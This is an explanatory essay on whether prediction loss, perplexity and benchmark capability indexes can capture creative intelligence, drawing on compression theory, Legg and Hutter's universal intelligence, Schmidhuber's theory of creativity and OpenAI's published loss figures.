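# Whether benchmark scores can capture creative intelligence: the limits of single-number capability measures

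## What do single capability numbers measure, and what is creative intelligence?

Single-number capability measures summarize an AI system's ability in one figure. Developers use them to compare models and to forecast how strong the next one will be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies also base shared safety standards on such a measure, one of how well a model predicts text. Critics argue that these figures measure narrow kinds of performance and leave out creativity, which means producing things that are both new and valuable.

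### How a language model learns

The measures apply mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write an essay, a computer program or a mathematical proof, the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and computes new probabilities for the next token.

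Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training. Developers gather a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Dolma, an openly available English pretraining dataset, contains three trillion tokens. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature, so a model learns some of each as it gets better at prediction. The model at the end of pretraining is called a base model.

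Post-training is all the training after that. Jurafsky and Martin describe two parts of it. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples that pair a request with a good response. In alignment, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning more generally, which rewards outputs that score well by a rule the developers choose. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

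### Prediction loss and perplexity

Prediction loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that came next. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, the formula is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

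| Token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6931 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.3863 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2231 |

The prediction loss is the average of the last column, 0.768. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{0.768}$, which is 2.15. Equivalently, the product of the three probabilities is 0.1, and perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, 10. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,000.

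Because the loss is an average of logarithms, one confident mistake can raise it a lot. If the model in the example had given the second token a probability of 0.01 and nothing else had changed, the loss would be 1.84 and the perplexity 6.3.

Perplexity also depends on how a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. Suppose another model gives the same passage the same overall probability, 0.1, but its tokenizer divides the passage into two tokens instead of three. Its perplexity is then the square root of 10, or 3.16, which makes it look like a much worse predictor than the first model even though it predicts the passage equally well. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity mainly to compare models that share a tokenizer. Evaluators also have to compute perplexity on text that the model did not see in training, since a model that had memorised the passage would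 get a low loss by recalling it rather than predicting it.

### Benchmarks and capability indexes

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from medicine to law. One microeconomics question is about why governments discourage monopolies, and the correct answer of the four is that consumers lose out through higher prices and lower output. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Other benchmarks require working computer code or a numerical answer, but their designers also decide what counts as success before the model begins.

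Public benchmarks have a weakness that Jurafsky and Martin call data contamination. MMLU is on the web, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model's training data may include some of the questions. If so, the model's score overstates what it can do.

A capability index estimates a model's general ability as a single number, based on its results on many benchmarks. One example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale because each gives only a narrow picture of ability and soon saturates, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

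### What creativity is

Psychologists who study creativity mostly define a creative product as one that is new and valuable, although some say "original" instead of new and "effective" or "useful" instead of valuable. Runco and Jaeger set out this "standard definition" in a 2012 article, which Kim and Runco describe in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* as the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*. A product must meet both conditions, so the definition excludes a random string of a thousand letters, which is almost certainly new but worthless, and a multiplication table, which is useful but very old.

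Researchers agree on the definition but not on how to score it. Kim and Runco report that turning it into a numerical rule has proved difficult. One reason is that if a judge scores newness and value separately and adds the two, a random string gets half marks for being new, even though it has no value.

Creative intelligence, on this definition, is the ability to produce things that meet both conditions. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolchild who works out unaided why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has been creative in the personal sense only. Every idea that is new to history is also new to the person who has it, and Boden thinks the personal kind is the one that needs explaining, because the rare achievements rest on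 processes that everybody uses, for instance in making a witty remark. The distinction is hard to apply to language models, because an idea is new to a model if the model did not pick it up in training, and that can be very hard to establish among trillions of tokens.

Boden also distinguishes three ways to reach a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Puns also do this. JAPE, a joke-writing program from the 1990s, searched a network of more than 30,000 linked words for suitable pairings and produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."

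Another way to be creative is to explore what Boden calls a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking whose rules are mostly unspoken, such as a theory of molecules, a school of painting or a national cuisine. The explorer looks for possibilities within the rules that nobody has tried. Boden considers the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do to be exploration of this kind, including what Mozart did for most of his working life.

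More rarely, someone changes the space itself. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms with two loose ends, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé gave up that rule when he proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible to think. She admits that the line between exploring a space and changing it is blurred. Even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

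In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of these kinds of creativity for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A program could easily pair stored concepts in new ways, but picking out the valuable pairs takes the huge stock of associations that an adult builds up over a lifetime, and no AI system had one then. For example, a reader needs to know about mending clothes and about worry to see why Macbeth's image of sleep knitting up a ravelled sleeve fits. Pretraining has since given language models a very large stock of associations, so Boden's ranking may well be out of date. Her point about selection still applies, since a model with more associations also has more worthless combinations to reject.

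### Solving an unfamiliar problem

Critics of single numbers often mention creativity and solving new problems together, and the two do overlap. The online psychology textbook Noba gives a creative solution to a difficult problem as its example of a creative idea. In *Creativity*, Lubart and Thornhill-Miller distinguish creative thinking from routine thinking by noting that people use it when they want a new idea or a new solution. Someone who solves an unfamiliar problem with a new approach has made something that is new, at least to them, and that has value because it works. This meets the standard definition of creativity in Boden's personal sense.

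An unfamiliar problem may not need a new approach, though. Perhaps nobody has ever multiplied two particular twelve-digit numbers, but the method children learn at school will still work. Patent law rules out cases like this by requiring that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art", and anyone skilled in arithmetic could see at once how to do the multiplication. Boden mentions an AI program whose design met this requirement decades ago, a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent.

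Some creative work does not solve a problem that anyone had set. A painter who develops a new style has no answer to check it against. A scientist's main contribution may be a question that nobody had thought to ask. An examiner can set unfamiliar problems and often tell whether a solution works, but cannot test in the same way whether someone can find a problem worth solving.

### Three different objections

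People who complain that a single capability number misses creativity can mean at least three things, and they often shift from one to another. They may mean that the number barely moves when creative ability changes, in which case a more sensitive number would solve the problem. They may mean that creativity is a separate ability from the one the number measures, which would call for a second number alongside the first. Or they may mean that no test fixed in advance can measure creativity, in which case more numbers of the same sort won't help, and people have to judge creative work after it exists. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

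The complaint that the number barely moves is easiest to understand for prediction loss, which is an average over every token. Suppose a new idea in a text of 10,000 tokens depends on ten of them. One model gives each of those ten tokens a probability of 0.01, and another gives each of them 0.5. The second model is much better at predicting the new idea, but its loss is only about 0.004 lower. If the text also contains 500 commas, giving each comma a probability 8 percent higher would lower the loss by about the same amount, so the loss alone can't show which improvement occurred.

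In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A base model's loss cannot reflect that progress, because developers measure it before post-training starts. However, this example concerns general ability rather than creativity, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between the two models.

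Researchers could test this objection by comparing the creative work of models with nearly the same loss or nearly the same index score. Large differences in the work would count against the number. But a number that changes only slightly can still be useful. A fever is a rise of only a few degrees, and thermometers are useful because they are precise and the rise reliably accompanies illness. Similarly, a small change in loss or index score can be informative if the measurement has little noise and the same small change consistently accompanies the same large change in creative work. The objection could also hold for prediction loss but not for a capability index, since an index can use benchmark results from models that have been through post-training.

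Even if a number measures one ability perfectly, creativity may be a different ability, just as a sprinter's exact time over 100 metres doesn't show how she would do in a marathon. Boden's view counts against this separation, because she holds that creativity is a feature of human intelligence in general and not the product of a special faculty. But hers is a claim about how minds work, and it doesn't settle whether a score for one ability would also predict creativity. Sprinting and marathon running both use the legs, yet a good time in one doesn't imply a good time in the other, and few people excel at both.

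Evidence on whether creative intelligence is a separate ability comes from comparing scores. In people, researchers can check whether those who do well on intelligence tests also produce more creative work, and how much creative work varies among people with equal intelligence scores. A separate ability would be a good explanation for that variation if the same people came out ahead on one creative task after another, but luck or specialised knowledge would be a better one if the order changed with every task. Researchers can make the same comparison among AI models, but newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so two distinct abilities could rise together from one generation to the next. Comparing models with similar overall scores is therefore more informative.

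The objection to fixed tests would apply to any benchmark, however well made. An answer key can include only the answers its writer can foresee, and nobody foresees an idea that is new to history. Human judges do not entirely solve this problem, because an idea that changes a conceptual space may break the rules they would use to judge it. Boden's examples are Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for claiming that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. Also, once good answers to a creativity test are on the web, a model can learn them in pretraining and then repeat answers that were original when the test came out.

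The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She thinks they can do better by adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which assumes that testing can work in principle.

Part of the case against fixed tests is conceptual, so correlations alone cannot settle it. But the case assumes that fixing a test means fixing the answers, and evidence can check that assumption. An unsolved mathematical conjecture is a counterexample, because the question is set in advance without an answer key, yet a computer can verify a proof that nobody expected. It is less clear how much creative work is like this, since a proof has a standard of correctness that a poem lacks. A fixed test might also predict creative work without requiring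 any. If people who scored well on one produced work years later that experts came to value, the test would be informative even if nobody had created anything new while taking it. The equivalent for AI models would be to compare their scores at release with their later discoveries.

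## Why would predicting text well be a sign of intelligence?

The theoretical argument for prediction loss as a measure of intelligence has two parts. The first is a mathematical result from the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, that predicting a text well and compressing it into a small file are the same task. The second is the disputed philosophical claim that compressing something well means understanding it.

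### From prediction to compression

Suppose someone wants to send the word THEN as a string of 0s and 1s, using an alphabet of 32 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation). If the sender has no idea which symbols are likely, each one takes five bits, because $2^5 = 32$, so the word takes 20 bits.

A sender who knows some English can give likely letters short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Short codes are limited because the receiver must be able to tell where each code ends, so no code can be the beginning of another. If "0" stands for one letter, every other code has to start with 1, so half of the possible codes are used up. In general, a code of $k$ bits uses up $2^{-k}$ of the possible codes. Messages are shortest on average when each letter's share of the possible codes equals its probability, so a letter with probability $p$ gets a code of $-\log_2 p$ bits.

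The table compares three predictors, with probabilities rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Letter | No knowledge of English | Knows how common each letter is | Also uses the letters so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1/32, 5 bits | 1/8, 3 bits | 1/8, 3 bits |
| H | 1/32, 5 bits | 1/16, 4 bits | 1/2, 1 bit |
| E | 1/32, 5 bits | 1/8, 3 bits | 1/2, 1 bit |
| N | 1/32, 5 bits | 1/16, 4 bits | 1/8, 3 bits |
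| Total | 20 bits | 14 bits | 8 bits |

The receiver can decode the 8-bit version by running the same predictor. After the receiver decodes T, its copy of the predictor also gives H a probability of 1/2, so both sides use the same one-bit code for H.

Real models produce probabilities like 0.44, which don't correspond to a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole message at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each letter, multiplying its width by that letter's probability. The message "THEN" ends up with an interval 1/256 wide, which eight binary digits are enough to identify. According to Greene (2026) in *Compression and Intelligence*, the encoded length of a long text is within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

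The average number of bits per token is the prediction loss in different units. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits, so a loss of 0.768 is about 1.1 bits per token. Training a model to lower its loss therefore trains it to compress text.

A bad predictor can be worse than none. If a coin lands heads three times in four, a sender who knows this needs an average of 0.81 bits to transmit each toss. A sender who assumes a fair coin needs 1 bit, and one who expects tails three times in four needs 1.6.

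Any compression program can also be used to predict text. One can add each possible next word to a text, and the word that makes the compressed file grow least is the program's best guess. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) showed that even gzip, an ordinary file compressor, can generate new data this way.

In their better-known result, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. This suggests that training on text gives a model some general ability to pick up patterns. But these figures leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and which a receiver would need in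 order to decompress the data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gives the usual reply, that the model's size becomes negligible when the same model compresses enough data.

The Large Text Compression Benchmark, a long-running contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, is stricter because it counts the size of the decompression program and its stored weights. *tufazip* (He, 2026) took second place in September 2026 with a total of 105.39 megabytes. That is about 0.84 bits per byte, while *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 2.58 for gzip on Wikipedia text. tufazip stores only 4.33 megabytes of weights and learns the rest as it works through the file. The decompressor repeats the same learning, so the final weights don't have to be sent.

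### Why good compression might require understanding

A compressor can shorten text by using patterns that are easy to find, such as letter frequencies and spelling, and can shorten it further by using grammar. After that, most of the remaining savings come from knowing about the text's subject. Predicting the next move in a chess commentary takes some skill at chess, and predicting the last line of a proof takes some mathematics. A compressor without this knowledge guesses wrong more often, and wrong guesses add bits to the compressed text.

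In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. A machine passes the Turing test if judges can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. A program that compressed human dialogue extremely well would have to predict which replies were probable at each point, so it could also produce convincing replies. Compression also gives a score instead of a pass or fail, and it doesn't require judges. The Hutter Prize, set up in 2006 on the same principle, pays for improvements in compressing text from Wikipedia, originally a 100-megabyte sample.

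Legg and Hutter (2007) reported in *Universal Intelligence* that the best compressors then needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument, needed about 1. By 2023, a fairly small model, LLaMA-7B, had reached 0.709 bits on a sample of Wikipedia text, according to *LLMZip* (2023). The comparison favours the model, since its training data included Wikipedia. Even so, the result makes it hard to use compression as a common scale for people and machines, because LLaMA-7B was plainly worse than an educated adult at most things that require thought. Text prediction also improves with exposure to more text and more reliable information about how often one word follows another, and the model had the advantage in both.

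Legg and Hutter also mention the criticism that a powerful compressor might be hard to turn into a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a lot about getting by in the world, but almost none of it would help compress an encyclopedia.

Compression can help with unfamiliar problems as well as with encyclopedias. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a puzzle solver with no neural network. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver looks for the short program that best accounts for them. It solved 13 percent of a public set of puzzles designed to be hard for AI, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. The solver uses compression to judge which candidate program is best, but it needs a separate search procedure to generate the candidates.

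### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to derive a single number for intelligence from these ideas is Legg and Hutter's. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

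- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
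- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments can't all count equally in an average. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, so it has to guess from what it has seen, and the weights ensure that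 agents that guess simple explanations do well on average.

A short program that reproduces an agent's observations is a compressed version of them, so preferring simple explanations amounts to preferring good compression. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, considers every environment consistent with its history, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

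Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low on this measure because it plays one fairly complex game superbly and can do nothing else.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. Legg and Hutter's case rests partly on what people already count as intelligent, as the number series shows. Someone who doubts that simpler explanations are more likely to be true could accept the rest of the formula and still want different weights.

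A more practical objection is that nobody can compute the measure. Finding the shortest program that produces something would require running every shorter program to rule it out, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and they accept this definition even though they can check for only some patterns. A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to build such a test.

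The choice of reference machine is harder to defend. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the machine that runs it. This hardly matters for compression. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits, switching languages adds at most 1,000 bits to any compressed file, which is negligible for a file of a billion bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, a difference of 1,000 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

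Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score can depend on the choice of machine. In one of their examples, 99.9 percent of the total weight goes to an environment where the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to none. Any agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. With a suitable choice of machine, any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score close to the minimum if it was built for a different machine from the one used to score it.

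Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude machines like these, which seem contrived. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that puts a "do nothing" agent within about 0.001 of the top could run the standard machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits.

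Leike and Hutter's result barely affects prediction. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data gradually correct any strange starting assumptions. But an agent that starts out convinced that leaving its room would be a disaster never leaves, and so never learns otherwise. Compression is therefore a more robust measure than universal intelligence, but a narrower one, because it doesn't cover choosing what to do. Legg and Hutter criticise tests that only involve prediction, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

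They also answer the complaint that their formula ignores creativity. They argue that creativity, "appropriately defined", would help an agent adapt to difficult environments, so the formula already includes it to the extent that it has measurable effects. That works well for a problem with a checkable solution, but for a new style of painting, somebody has to decide what the reward is before the formula applies.

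### Schmidhuber's theory of creativity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the main attempt to explain creativity in terms of compression, a theory he developed over two decades and summarised in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). His creative agent has two parts. One is a compressor that keeps learning to store the record of everything the agent has observed in fewer bits. The other chooses the agent's actions and is rewarded for the compressor's progress, measured as the number of bits that a round of learning saves in storing the same record.

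An agent can watch three screens, each showing a thousand binary digits. The first shows coin tosses, which take 1,000 bits to store both before and after learning, so the agent gains nothing. The second shows only zeros, which the agent can already describe in a few bits, so it gains nothing there either. The digits on the third follow a rule that the agent doesn't know yet. If it works out the rule and can then store the digits in 60 bits, it gains 940 bits, but it has no reason to keep watching afterwards. An agent that seeks such gains loses interest in noise and in what is already obvious to it, and looks for patterns it is close to working out.

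Schmidhuber applies the same account to science, art and humour. A physicist who finds a law of gravity can describe many falling objects in one line. A joke sets up one expectation and then gives the listener a different way to make sense of the whole story. Artists and scientists also create such data themselves, by composing music or designing experiments.

The theory fits Boden's personal sense of creativity quite well. The pattern must be new to the agent, or there would be nothing to gain, and the bits saved supply the value. But this is probably not the right kind of value. An agent could make steady progress for years by learning the bus timetables of one city after another. A vaccine is valuable mainly because it prevents disease, regardless of how much it helps anyone compress their observations. And since progress is relative to the learner, what counts as a breakthrough for a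 slow learner may be trivial for a quicker one.

Even if the theory is only partly right, it identifies two things that prediction loss leaves out. One is the rate of improvement. Evaluators compute the loss of a finished model with its weights fixed, so a model that learned a pattern from ten examples can have the same loss as one that needed ten million. Loss falls from one model to the next, but that progress comes from developers changing the data, computing power and training method. A model can also pick up patterns within a long document as it reads, but averaging the loss over all the tokens hides how quickly it does so. He's Wikipedia compressor comes closer to what Schmidhuber has in mind, because it learns as it compresses and slow learning makes the final file larger.

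The other omission is the choice of what to look at. He's compressor also lacks this choice, since it has to take Wikipedia in the order given. In any test on a fixed text, somebody else has already decided what is worth reading, so the score can't reflect an ability to choose a promising question or run an experiment nobody had thought of.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki's case for perplexity depends less on this theory than on how developers build AI systems. In his view, most AI techniques, which from a distance might look like separate methods for particular skills, are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. If so, measuring the compressor measures the source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure what developers have managed to get out of it so far.

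He supports this with OpenAI's own history. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that loss on a set of OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. As the loss fell, models first became able to converse fluently, then to reason usefully in writing, which made the later reasoning models possible. Large gains in computer security and mathematics followed. At about 0.76, models solved open mathematical problems, and the solutions arrived "one after another" in a single Slack thread. Benchmarks saturated and had to be replaced, but the loss remained usable throughout.

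This is evidence that lower loss and new abilities arrived together, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which abilities a given loss will bring. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today.

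He thinks this uncertainty is a reason for shared limits. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable as models improve. Developers would then set the next limit. A number that falls reliably as general ability grows could be useful for setting these limits even if it didn't predict which abilities would emerge, because the limits are meant to cover abilities nobody has foreseen.

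KIberblick reports that Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different data, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with other companies'. Tokenizers also make comparison harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. The compression view suggests that companies could address the tokenizer problem by reporting the total bits needed to encode the same text instead of an average per token. They would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

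He also accepts that perplexity doesn't show which tasks a model can do, and that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The second point makes it hard to treat perplexity as a measure of what a system can do now. It fits better with the view that loss indicates a model's potential, and that later training determines how much of that potential developers can use. If so, two systems with the same loss could differ a great deal in practice, and a limit on loss alone would not account for the difference.

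Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go. Any text contains some things that even a perfect reader couldn't predict, such as a name the author picked at random, so the loss has a floor above zero. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.65, but about an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki warns that near the floor, small improvements in the loss could correspond to large jumps in ability.

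## How closely does prediction loss follow what models can do?

Prediction loss follows benchmark scores closely among base models, but much less closely among finished models. This is because developers have made large gains in post-training since 2024, and loss doesn't measure those gains.

### Base models in 2024

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured how well 31 public models, from developers such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, compressed web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each. They chose the newest text they could find, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it, and measured compression in bits per character instead of bits per token, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't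 matter. They then compared the compression results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas and −0.93 overall, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line as the number of bits fell. A straight line therefore accounts for 86 to 90 percent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). The models' average scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line. Rewording a prompt can change a score by that much, so the line fitted about as well as anyone could expect.

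The result depended on matching the text to the task. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers used compression of web pages to predict mathematics scores, or compression of code to predict general knowledge. On MMLU, whose questions come largely from exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. A model has a different loss for each kind of text, so somebody has to choose which one to report. Code may also be a special case. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated code as ordinary language, although it has a strict grammar that rules out ambiguity.

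A few models did better on the benchmarks than their compression predicted. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored above the fitted line in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit because the models had apparently been trained on questions from two of the benchmarks. DeepSeek's programming models also scored above the line, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained them on material similar to the tests, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. In both cases, training on a particular kind of task probably raised scores more than it improved general text prediction.

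The study covered only base models, because post-trained models are no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text. Huang and colleagues also mentioned the belief, common at the time, that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes relatively little afterwards. That belief became hard to defend soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, later the same year.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

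In November 2026, Pachocki published figures for 13 base models, all tested on the same internal OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of their training data. KIberblick gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, lists 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. In the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01, which lowered perplexity from 2.48 to 2.46. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876.

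The loss then fell below 0.8 in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, around the level at which Pachocki says models began solving open mathematical problems. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They left out the unreleased model and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate, but takes about eleven months at the later one. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR gives a range of about four to ten.

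OpenAI's models have not improved on capability indexes in step with their prediction loss, which was almost flat until early 2026 and then began to fall quickly. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, that the best scores on Epoch AI's index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for the change, though their loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend.

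Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December. They proposed that a model's benchmark results depend both on how well its base model predicts and on how effectively it uses a long series of output tokens, for instance to plan, try an approach and correct a mistake. The indexes let models write as many tokens as they need, within limits, so getting better at using those tokens raises a model's scores without changing its base model's loss.

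Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In one year, 12 of those points could come from better use of output tokens and 3 from better prediction. The next year, those contributions could be reversed. The loss would then fall much faster, while the index would keep rising at the same rate.

These numbers are invented, but they show the explanation's weak point, which is that one source of progress has to slow down just as the other speeds up, by about the right amount. METR calls the note a possible explanation and says such notes get less review than its reports.

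gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a history of OpenAI's pretraining that would make the coincidence less surprising. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of computing power available for larger models. While pretraining was stuck, most of OpenAI's progress would have had to come from post-training. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations of the break should have to beat it.

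### Doubts about OpenAI's data

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. One of his objections is that OpenAI tested the models on code, which developers have emphasized more in training recent models. A model could then get much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at predicting other text, and the curve would exaggerate its general progress.

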